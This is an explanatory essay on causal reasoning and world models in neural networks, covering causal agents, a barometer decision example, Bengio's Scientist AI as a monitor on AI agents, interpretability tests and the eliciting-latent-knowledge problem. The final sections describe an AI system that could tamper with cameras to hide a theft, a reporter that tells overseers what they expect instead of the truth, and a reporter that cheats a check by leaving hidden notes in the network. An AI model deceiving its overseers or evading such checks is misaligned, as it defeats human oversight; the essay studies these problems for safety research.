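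In the training tasks, the variable D never influenced the variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agents on graphs in which D was the strongest influence on E and the goal was to raise E. The agents ran their own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the best strategy more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, agents told which five mattered could experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations they had not seen in training.

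The researchers also gave a language model, Chinchilla, four worked examples of a puzzle in which the player must experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture earns a reward. The examples covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could solve new puzzles about the third only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Neither experiment contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem is about what follows from observational facts, and these recordings contained interventions and their results. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, experimental data are still experimental when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment. The agents also learned a procedure for investigating graphs and used it to collect the missing evidence themselves, rather than inferring the new graphs from the recordings. In a further test, agents that could observe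 a new system but not intervene on it failed the task.

This qualifies Pearl's view that systems trained on data can't get beyond the level of seeing. A language model's training text contains many reports of experiments, so a model trained only to predict text may still learn about doing. These agents avoided the trap in the box game because their expert chose actions using experimental results that the recordings showed, whereas the expert in the box game relied on knowledge that the recordings left out. The tasks had only a handful of variables and no feedback loops, though, and the researchers expect systems that also learn by acting to do better.

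### Whether to move the needle

A person may have to act before anyone has run an experiment. Suppose a storm costs a harbour town 100 units, and holding the barometer's needle at "high" for a day costs 5. Storms come on 31 per cent of days. If the barometer causes storms, holding the needle high reduces this to 13.2 per cent and saves an average of 17.8 units a day in storm costs, but if air pressure causes both the reading and the storms, holding the needle saves nothing.

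Let c be the town's credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the barometer causes storms. Holding the needle high gains 17.8c − 5 on average, so it is worthwhile when c is above 5/17.8, or about 0.28. The town therefore can have reason to hold the needle high even if it is fairly confident that the barometer doesn't cause storms, because the possible saving is much larger than the cost.

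Suppose a free experiment would reveal with certainty which model is right. With c = 0.5 and no experiment, the town would hold the needle high and expect to gain 8.9 − 5 = 3.9. With the experiment, it would hold the needle high only if doing so works, which gives an even chance of gaining 12.8, or 6.4 on average. The experiment is therefore worth 2.5 for one day's decision, and more if the town uses the answer repeatedly. Its value peaks at about 3.6 when c is near 0.28, where the town's two choices would be about equally good without the experiment. With c = 0.95 it is worth only 0.25, because the result would probably not change what the town does.

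Real experiments can cause losses, and their results are not decisive. Suppose the town starts with c = 0.5 and holds the needle high for ten days. Three storms in that time, about as many as the pressure model predicts, would lower the credence to 0.277, barely under the threshold for giving up. Holding the needle low would separate the two models faster, because the pressure model then predicts storms on 31 per cent of days and the barometer model on 66 per cent. But if the barometer does cause storms, each day with the needle held low adds an average of 35 to the town's losses.

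The town can also close the shutters, an option that does not depend on the answer. Suppose this costs 10 and halves the damage from a storm. The table shows the average daily cost of each policy.

| Policy | Pressure causes both | Barometer causes storms |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Hold the needle high | 36.0 | 18.2 |
| Close the shutters every day | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Close the shutters when the reading is low | 23.3 | 23.3 |

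Closing the shutters is an umbrella decision, so the two models agree about it. This option also changes what the town should do about the needle, which can't warn anyone while it is being held in place. Holding it high now has to beat a loss of 23.3 instead of 31, which requires a credence c of about 0.72. With c = 0.5, the town should leave the needle alone and watch it.

### Averages, worst cases and robust choices

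The town's calculation averages the result of each action over the candidate models, weighted by the credence in each. It can use any number of models, but it needs a weight for each one. Observationally equivalent models make the records equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the records don't change their relative weights. People who dismiss the barometer model are relying on what they know about instruments, not on the records.

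Someone who doubts their credences can look at the worst case instead, but caution alone doesn't determine what to do, because two cautious rules can disagree. If the only options are to hold the needle high or do nothing, a rule that minimises the worst possible loss recommends doing nothing, since the loss is then at most 31, compared with a possible 36 for holding the needle high. A rule that minimises the greatest possible regret recommends holding the needle high, since that could turn out to be only 5 worse than the best choice, while doing nothing could be 12.8 worse.

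One can also find limits that hold for every causal structure compatible with the records. On 66 per cent of days the needle would read high anyway. Holding it there should change nothing, so the storms that come with high readings would still occur, on 8.7 per cent of all days. The records do not show what would happen on the other 34 per cent if someone held the needle high. Storms might come on none of those days or on all of them, so the probability of a storm with the needle held high is between 0.087 and 0.427.

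After the cost of holding the needle, the town could gain up to 17.3 a day or lose up to 16.7. Neither model predicts that holding the needle high could bring more storms, but the records alone don't rule it out. Bounds like these don't rely on a short list of theories, but they are often too wide to decide anything.

If an action, such as closing the shutters, does well under every candidate model, the town can take it without settling the causal question. The predictivist's advice works in this situation, and looking for such an action is often easier than finding the true causal graph. But when no such action exists, the best action depends on which model is correct, and a lot is at stake, the causalist is right that the town should run an experiment.

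### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2025 to build this kind of caution into AI systems. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, compares it to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand data but plans no experiments. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things nobody has directly observed.)

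The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given all the data. In principle it averages over every theory that could explain the data:

P(storm | do(high)) = Σ P(storm | do(high), theory) × P(theory | data).

With equal credence in the two barometer models, this gives 0.5 × 0.132 + 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.22. A network trained in the ordinary way might learn only one of the models and output 0.13 with no indication of uncertainty.

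The statements are in ordinary language, so people could ask about causes that never appear in the data as labelled variables. Because much of what people write is false, Bengio would mark each item in the training data either as true, such as a proven theorem, or only as something somebody wrote. The system would have to consider explanations for why somebody wrote a statement, including that the writer was mistaken or had a motive. People would then ask the system whether a statement is true, rather than what a person would say.

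To judge a risky action, Bengio would use Scientist AI to assess whether the probability of harm lies in a given range, because it is rarely certain whether harm will occur. The statement about the range is either true or false, and the system can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". He would permit an action only if the system is confident that the probability of harm is below a limit people have set. Scientist AI could serve in this way as a check on another AI agent that proposes the actions.

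#### Its assumptions

Bengio argues that confident answers will be trustworthy as data and computing power increase without limit. He accepts that the system may leave out some things it could have worked out. The argument also requires that the system has no two-way contact with the world during training and no incentive to reduce its errors after people start using it. Otherwise it might learn to make predictions that cause themselves to come true, as the radiotherapy model did by accident.

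He expects training to avoid goal-directed predictors because they are so rare. He compares this to playing Go at random, where a player with a 1 per cent chance of making a good move each time has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of making 100 in a row. But training does not pick predictors at random, so his argument also requires that training not push the system towards goal-directed ones.

The causal hierarchy theorem applies to Scientist AI too. Where its data leave the causal structure open, its answers about interventions will partly reflect the weights it gave the theories beforehand. Reports of experiments in its training text will settle some of these questions. For the others, a system that works as intended should report its uncertainty, and the rule would then block the action. Blocking the action is safer than guessing, but the rule could also block the experiment that would resolve the uncertainty,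 and sometimes doing nothing is the dangerous choice. Bengio suggests that people could later use the system to plan experiments.

#### When every candidate theory is wrong

Averaging over theories protects people only if at least one of them is close to the truth. Suppose the harbour master uses the town's barometer to decide when to warn ships. Holding the needle high would stop the warnings, and ships would sail into storms. Both barometer models imply that holding the needle high never makes storms more likely, so averaging them would also make it look safe. More weather records would not reveal the danger, because the needle affects ships through the harbour master's decisions, not through the weather.

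Bengio's use of language partly answers this objection. A system that can consider any statement people can express has far more than two theories available, and "someone relies on this barometer" is easy to express. But a trained network only approximates the posterior, so it may still give almost no weight to a theory the system could express. The "unknown" answer helps only if the network detects that its theories may be incomplete. A stricter rule would block an action if any reasonably plausible theory predicted too much harm, but it too would miss a danger that none of the theories includes.

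In the talk, Bengio presented Scientist AI as a research programme, not a working system, and he was still writing up some of the arguments. He has founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the method and build such a system. When asked which part might prove hardest, he named the meaning of the statements. A variable labelled "harm will occur" might come to stand for something else during training. He has arguments that this should not happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the system uses its terms as an ordinary language model would.

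## Tests of whether trained networks contain the structure attributed to them

Bengio's worry about a variable labelled "harm will occur" applies to any claim about what a network represents. Researchers may see a structure that the network doesn't use, or the network may use that structure even though it doesn't match the world. Several groups have devised tests to tell which is the case, and the same network often passes some and fails others.

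### Conditions for having a world model

Li and colleagues turned their fairly weak requirement into conditions that an experimenter can check. Cut a network in two at some layer. The first half turns the input into activations, and the second half turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g, usually a linear one, recovers from them a simple description φ of whatever produced the input:

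g(activations) = φ(world).

One example is a network that researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. φ is a person's judgement of the reviewer's mood, and g just returns that neuron's activation.

Three further conditions rule out uninteresting cases:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function recovers the same description from the input.
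- It is emergent if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. Finding a mood variable in a network whose task is to rate moods would surprise nobody.
- It is causal if it determines some aspect of the output. When the researchers fixed the mood neuron at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive ones.

The mood neuron does not determine which character comes next, so it explains only part of what the network does. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a general-purpose system like ChatGPT, and expect at most local models that work only for some kinds of input.

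"Causal" here describes the variable's effect on the network's output. It does not mean that the network is right about causes in the world.

### The limits of reading a variable

A successful readout, which researchers also call a probe, may reveal only what was already in the input. Barenholtz's word vectors, which predicted the coordinates of cities fairly well, are one example. Li and colleagues give another, based on a theorem by Floris Takens. The theorem implies that a long enough series of measurements of one quantity usually contains the whole state of the system. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and a few successive angles determine both. So if a network that receives only angles also represents the speed, it may not have learned much.

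Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each readout with two reference scores. The floor is the best score that some restricted part of the input allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the readout recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. The weight each study deserves depends on its sampling error, which the network is given, and on how much the true effects vary between studies, which it must infer. A readout of the total weight scored 0.64 on familiar data but only 0.40 when sampling error mattered more. However, the ceiling had also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The readout recovered 0.78 of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 0.82 after it. The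 network was therefore extracting about as much of the available information as before, although the lower score seemed to show that it no longer represented the total weight.

Garg then computed floors for four well-known claims about what language models and game-playing networks represent: geography, the Othello board, truth, and user demographics. Some held up, but the input text alone largely explained others.

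A readout score well above the baseline does not show that the network uses the variable. Suppose half of a layer's activations encode the weather and the later layers take input only from the other half. A readout of the whole layer would recover the weather, although the half that encodes it has no effect on the output. With thousands of activations to combine, a linear function can probably recover many features of the world that the network does not use.

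To test whether a network uses the structure encoded in its activations, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the output changes accordingly, as Balcells and colleagues did with language models' estimates of hidden states.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In 2022, in the best-known experiment of this kind, Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts list the squares the players chose but don't show the board, where discs change colour as players capture them. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves.

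The researchers could read the state of each square from the activations. When they edited the activations so that the readout showed a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board. This is good evidence that the network used something like a board, since the transcripts contained no description of one.

In their later paper on definitions, Li and colleagues cite closer studies of Othello-GPT, which found that it relied on a variety of brittle rules of thumb as well as a representation of the board. They conclude that its world model only partly explains its predictions.

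### A street map of Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network knows the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that picks a column at random, ignoring the game so far, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

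Their own criterion comes from automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states, with rules that say which moves each state allows and where each move leads. According to a classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two distinct states differ in some sequence of moves that one allows and the other does not, though the sequence may be long. This suggests two tests:

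- Compression: if two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two histories lead to different states, the network should allow the continuations that tell them apart after one but not the other.

In practice, the researchers counted the network as allowing a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1 per cent.

They tested transformers trained on directions for New York taxi rides. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by compass directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. (A third, whose routes allowed for traffic, did about as badly as the first.)

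| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next direction legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Current intersection readable from activations | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: share of distinguishing continuations found | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first network found the shortest possible route for 97 per cent of trips it had not seen in training. But when two routes brought the car to the same intersection with the same destination, the network usually treated the two situations differently, which a researcher who relied on the readout alone would have missed.

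Vafa and colleagues used an algorithm to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk network's routes for 6,400 trips. The algorithm used real streets where it could and added others only when a route required them. The resulting map included streets that pointed the wrong way, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the algorithm drew a much more accurate map, so random mistakes alone do not explain the network's false map. That map is partly an interpretation, though, because the researchers reconstructed it from the network's output and did not find it in the activations.

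They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with the legal one it ranked lowest. The shortest-route network completed 99 per cent of its trips without detours, 66 per cent with detours at 1 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent with detours at 10 per cent of steps. The random-walk network was far more robust, completing 74 per cent of its trips even when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its directions with random legal ones.

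I think the detour result shows that the shortest-route network lacks an important part of what makes a map useful, even though it was never trained on routes in which a car recovers from a wrong turn. Finding a new route from an unexpected place is one of the main uses of a map, and the network can't do it, whatever the reason. It still gives excellent directions when there are no detours. Its low distinction score may partly reflect its training, which did not reward giving wasteful but legal turns a probability above 1 per cent.

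Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and kept playing legally after the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while the version trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed immediately after such moves. Varied training data may matter more here than expert data, as Klindt and colleagues also found with their simulated robot arm.

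The same researchers tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression, and the others scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are poor evidence about current ones. The tests require only a model's outputs, so they would work on newer models too. But someone has to know the true states, which is easy for seating plans and hard for most of what people ask language models about.

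### Did a network that predicts orbits find Newton's law?

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also explains much else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also makes the step from Kepler to Newton.

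Vafa et al. (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then tested its inductive bias, which is how a learner generalizes from a small number of examples. If the network already used masses and distances, it should need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest.

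It did not manage this. After further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, its force predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force did not depend on distance at all:

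F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

When a learner received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law, so the procedure was not at fault.

#### Othello again

They applied the same idea to Othello. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to games that reach different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for same-board games and 0.62 for different-board games. A transformer with the same architecture but no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer better at learning labels that depend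 on the board.

A further experiment suggests why. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept only as much of the board as its original task required, much as MuZero's internal state had to support only predictions of reward, value and moves.

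This finding is compatible with the 2022 result because the two tests measure different things. An edit tests whether a variable affects the task a network already performs, while a transfer test examines whether the network builds on that variable when it learns a new task. A network could compute something like a board to predict moves and still not use it when trained further on another task.

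The orbit experiment leaves open whether the transformer represented force at all, but it shows that any such representation did not help with a task for which it should have been ideal. This result would discourage someone who hopes to discover new physics with a trained network, but would not matter to someone who only wants to know where a planet will be.

### Changing the training to get Newton

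Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from design choices in the orbit network, the first being how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the order of the bins only roughly (R² of about 0.86). Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

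In a simpler problem with one coordinate, they measured how the quality of such a learned map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The researchers therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors build up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the researchers added noise to the training positions to make the network correct them.

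These changes produced good predictions but not Newton's forces. A final change limited how many earlier positions the network received. With 100 positions, linear readouts recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network had apparently changed from a Keplerian to a Newtonian method.

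Two positions are enough because they contain the planet's current velocity, at least approximately, and the acceleration tells us how the velocity will change. If Δt is the time between observations,

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

For example, suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1 in the units that Liu and colleagues use, with Δt = 0.2. Measured along the line from the sun to the planet's middle position, its three successive positions are 0.98007, 1 and 0.98007. The formula gives an acceleration of −0.997, and the true value is −1.

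But this formula also weakens the evidence. It is linear, so anyone with the two inputs and the correct output can recover the force on a planet of known mass with simple arithmetic. A network that predicts the next position accurately and keeps its inputs may therefore pass the readout test almost automatically, so the force is not clearly emergent in the sense that Li and colleagues define.

Liu and colleagues relied on linear readouts and did not edit the force inside the network or repeat the transfer test that the earlier network had failed. Their simulations were also simpler, with one time interval and a sun whose pull never varied, so the network did not have to work out the role of mass. Their result casts doubt on the claim that transformers in general cannot learn Newtonian mechanics, but it does not yet show that any transformer has learned it.

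Liu and colleagues also found that the Keplerian networks made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would therefore pick a network that does not represent the force. The same pattern appeared with weather models. The choice would matter if something knocked the planet off course, because an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would then give the wrong path, whereas its last two positions would still determine the right one. The researchers expect the Newtonian kind of model to work better in conditions outside its training, but this is a conjecture.

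### Video generators

*World Models* reports that Sora, a video generator that OpenAI presented as a step towards simulating the world, started a debate about whether such systems are really world models. As with legal moves in Othello, realistic footage alone cannot settle the question. A system could generate a ball that falls convincingly in a familiar scene by applying a law of motion or by imitating other clips.

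For a stronger test, a tester could prompt a video generator for speeds, weights or collisions that its training footage lacks, and compare the resulting motion with a calculation. The tester could also change an object halfway through a clip, the equivalent of a detour, and check whether everything that depends on that object changes too. Failures would still be hard to interpret. A tester can set the mass of a simulated planet exactly, but can specify a heavy ball to a video generator only with words or a picture. If the ball moves wrongly, the error may come from how the system interpreted the request rather than from how it models the physics.

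### The triviality problem

Editing a network's activations seems to give the most direct evidence that the network uses a variable. But researchers must first choose which combination of activations represents the variable, and if they can choose any combination, an edit can succeed in almost any network.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. For example, a language model given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One hypothesis is that the model first works out the pattern of names and then uses it to pick a name. If the giver is the second person mentioned, it picks the first, and vice versa. To test this, researchers run the model on a sentence with the opposite pattern, copy the internal state thought to encode the pattern into the first run, and see whether the answer changes to "Kristi". This is the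 consistency test between levels of description, with the network as the detailed model and the hypothesis as the coarse one.

The variable need not correspond to any single neuron, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task. They make a few assumptions that usually hold at least approximately:

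- The set of possible inputs is finite, or at least one could list them one by one.
- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why, because they allow the map to do the computation that is then attributed to the network. Each input produces different activations, so the map can work out what the algorithm would have computed at that point and represent the answer as a coordinate. Every output can be produced by some activations, so the map can convert the swapped coordinates into activations that give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

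The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps for the name task on four Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. The maps also passed the test perfectly on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on random networks.

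### Restrictions on the map

Nobody has found a restriction that solves this problem without assuming something about how networks store information. The main proposals are:

- Give each variable its own neurons. This prevents elaborate re-description, but assumes that neurons are the natural units, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works with a related condition, in which each concept has its own block of low-level variables and researchers intervene on whole blocks.
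- Allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks store concepts along straight directions in the space of activations. Many seem to, but there is growing evidence of exceptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how far its linear maps can stretch their inputs, which should stop them from amplifying a faint signal.
- Prefer simpler maps. In the name task, simple maps succeeded only as the language model learned, while an eight-layer map succeeded throughout. But no principle says how much accuracy is worth how much extra complexity.
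- Require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, the maps failed. This assumes that a real mechanism would carry over to the new cases, which is reasonable for names but less obvious for a local world model.

I find the last requirement the most convincing because it relies least on a theory of how networks store concepts. However, some of the maps that fitted random networks also worked on test data resembling their training data, so the requirement is not a complete solution. How different the new cases should be is a matter of judgement.

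#### A false result with a linear map

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine an English language model with an extra neuron that encodes whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the activations represents whether the subject is singular or plural, and it determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

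Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra neuron is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and that the number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (+2, −1). A coordinate halfway between the two directions is proportional to their sum, which is −3 for the man and +1 for the woman. If we copy the woman's value into the man's sentence and leave the perpendicular coordinate unchanged, the new activations are (0, +1). The value along the number direction has changed from singular to plural, so the model now writes "are".

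The edit used a difference in a neuron that has no effect on the output to shift the model's activations along a direction that does affect it. Someone who saw only this edit might conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb. The unedited model still writes "The woman next to the counter is", which shows that this conclusion is wrong, but a parasite feature could be harder to spot if the false hypothesis agreed with the model's ordinary behaviour.

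The researchers report that a standard search with linear maps finds such features in real language models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a successful edit is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a variable. This doesn't overturn the Othello-GPT result, but it means that an edit is most convincing when there is independent evidence that the network normally connects the variable to the output in the same way.

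### Telling a coherent model from a useful one

Tests based on editing, detours and transfer can all expose a model that predicts well without representing the world consistently, but they can mislead in different ways. An edit can succeed even if the network lacks the structure, because the map used to interpret its activations may supply it. A transfer test can miss a variable that the network does use, because further training may not draw on it. Detours avoid both problems, since the network keeps its original task and nobody has to interpret its activations. But like the theorems about agents, they reveal only behaviour, which a huge lookup table could also produce.

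For a passenger, such a table would be as good as a map, so detours are the most relevant test of whether a model will keep working. The tester also has to choose the right detours. The shortest-route network's weakness appeared as soon as someone forced wrong turns on it, but the network could have been used for years without a wrong turn. Edits and transfer matter more to someone who wants to control a network or learn from it, because the results of those tests depend on the network's internal variables.

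Large language models are harder to test in these ways. The orbit and taxi networks each learned one small world whose states the researchers knew completely. A large language model trains on text about many subjects, and it could have a coherent model of one and a collection of habits for another. Neither a failure on Manhattan's streets nor a successful edit in that subject is therefore more than weak evidence about its grasp of chemistry. Researchers can run detour tests on a commercial system through its ordinary interface, but edits require access to its activations, which outsiders generally have only for openly available models.

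## Whether people can understand a world model whose causal account they cannot check

The researchers who tested the taxi and orbit networks already knew every street and every force, so they could see where a network went wrong. But people have the most to gain from a learned world model where they lack that knowledge. If a network predicts storms better than any meteorologist, someone might ask it why a storm is coming. A person who can't check the network's causal account may not be able to check that answer either.

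### The diamond and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. (This is the ELK problem in the title of Bengio's talk.) A network called the predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

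Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look the same as if the diamond were safe. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues want to get at this information rather than rely on extra cameras, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that make every camera show a safe diamond.

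They consider adding a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond's location in the predictor and puts it into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator looks up which points contain the diamond and picks the description that fits.
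- A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| Is the diamond there? | Diamond safe | Obvious theft | Theft hidden by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

The training cases come only from the first two columns, because nobody can label the third reliably. The reporters therefore make no errors in training, and more cases of the same kind would not distinguish them. If people mislabel a few cases, training even favours the simulator, because it copies their mistakes. This resembles the case of the two barometer models, except that the evidence there left open what causes storms, and here it leaves open how the reporter arrives at its answers.

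### Matching models by what would change

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski (2022) proposes using interventions to judge whether a translation is correct. On his proposal, a model corresponds to part of the world if changing a piece of the model has the same consequences as making the matching change in the world. For instance, changing the air pressure at one place in a computer simulation of a hurricane should affect the simulated winds much as the same change in a real hurricane would affect the real winds. We could then prefer the reporter whose translation best matches the predictor's causal structure with the one people have in mind.

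Demski points out that this fails if people and the predictor disagree about causal structure, for example because the predictor has the better causal model. People are often unsure what causes what, so he suggests fixing this by scoring a reporter against each causal hypothesis they take seriously and averaging the penalties, weighted by how probable they think each hypothesis is.

In the barometer example, suppose people give a credence of 0.9 to the pressure model and 0.1 to the barometer model. The two models' probabilities of a storm differ by 0.35 when someone holds the needle low. If we use that difference as the penalty for a mismatch, a reporter that attributes the pressure model to the predictor has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035, while one that attributes the barometer model to it has an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315.

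The more plausible story therefore gets the better score, which is usually sensible. But if the predictor does contain the barometer model, the faithful reporter gets the worse score. And if the predictor has learned a structure that nobody has thought of, no hypothesis in the average will match it. Demski treats human beliefs as some evidence about a reporter when nobody has access to the truth, not as the gold standard, but that evidence is weakest where the predictor has learned the most that people don't know.

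Another problem for the proposal is that a program can calculate a cause from its effect, even if it represents the causal relationship correctly. For example, it might infer yesterday's pressure from today's storm. Editing the storm in the program would then change the figure for yesterday's pressure, although stopping a real storm would not change the past.

#### Asking the reporter to make the changes

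Demski therefore proposed that the reporter, besides answering questions, should show how to alter the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if some intervention had taken place. The reporter would answer each question separately, with no information about whether anyone had altered the predictor. People would then check whether its answers with and without interventions fit together as their own causal model predicts.

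In the vault example, people could ask for the predictor to be changed so that it represents a thief having taken the diamond while the footage still shows it. They would then run the reporter on the altered predictor to find out where the diamond is. A direct translator would use the predictor's internal state and output that the diamond was stolen, whereas a simple human simulator would use the footage and output that it is safe. However complicated the case, people would know the second answer was false because they had specified the theft themselves.

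But Demski also found that the reporter could cheat by leaving a note in some part of the predictor whenever it makes an alteration. Later it could read the note, work out what a person who knew about the theft would say, and give that answer while ignoring the rest of the predictor. He hoped that people might notice such a reporter always reading the same part of the predictor. That check could fail too if the notes were scattered through the network.

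Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists his entry among the winners. The organisers gave prizes to proposals they thought overcame all the counterexamples listed so far, so winning did not mean that a proposal had solved the problem.

Interventions are also an awkward test of what a predictor "knows". Suppose a predictor has data showing that someone pushed the first domino in a row, and correctly predicts that the last will fall. If a hand stops the last domino, the prediction stays the same, because the data doesn't include the hand. By this test, the predictor did not know that the last domino would fall, even though it predicted the fall correctly. Demski thinks a better standard is how reliably the reporter's answers match the facts, but warns that answers that are reliable in training can become unreliable once people use the system.

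### An interpretation that makes every answer true

Even if someone could guarantee that training produces a translator and never a human simulator, a logician would still have an objection. To interpret a set of sentences, logicians assign an object to each name and a property or relation to each predicate, then ask whether the sentences are true under that assignment. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic implies that any consistent set of sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians can build one from numbers alone.

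Here the approved answers are the sentences, and the predictor's internals are the raw material. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the approved answers true. One such interpretation connects "diamond" to the network's representation of diamonds. Another might connect it to the representation of eggs, if that gives the same answers.

More answers rule out some of these accidents. If a network contains 1,000 unrelated on-off quantities, about 125 will match three yes-or-no answers by chance, about one will match ten, and almost certainly none will match twenty. But a reporter isn't limited to single quantities, and a flexible enough function of the network's state can fit any list of answers. This is the same triviality problem that arises in interpreting networks.

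Rewarding the reporter for accurate answers about the vault would not solve this problem, because it would change the task from reporting the predictor's representation to reporting the facts. If the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as safe, a reporter that used other information to get the right answer would report that the thief has it. That answer would be useful, but people would also need the predictor's mistaken representation to understand why the system chose a plan that let the thief in.

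A reporter could instead learn from specialists who study networks' internals and approve answers based on which part of the network they rely on. The specialists could also follow a concept from when it first appears in training, much as one can trace a planet's name back to the people who first used it. The reporter would still copy any systematic mistakes the specialists make.

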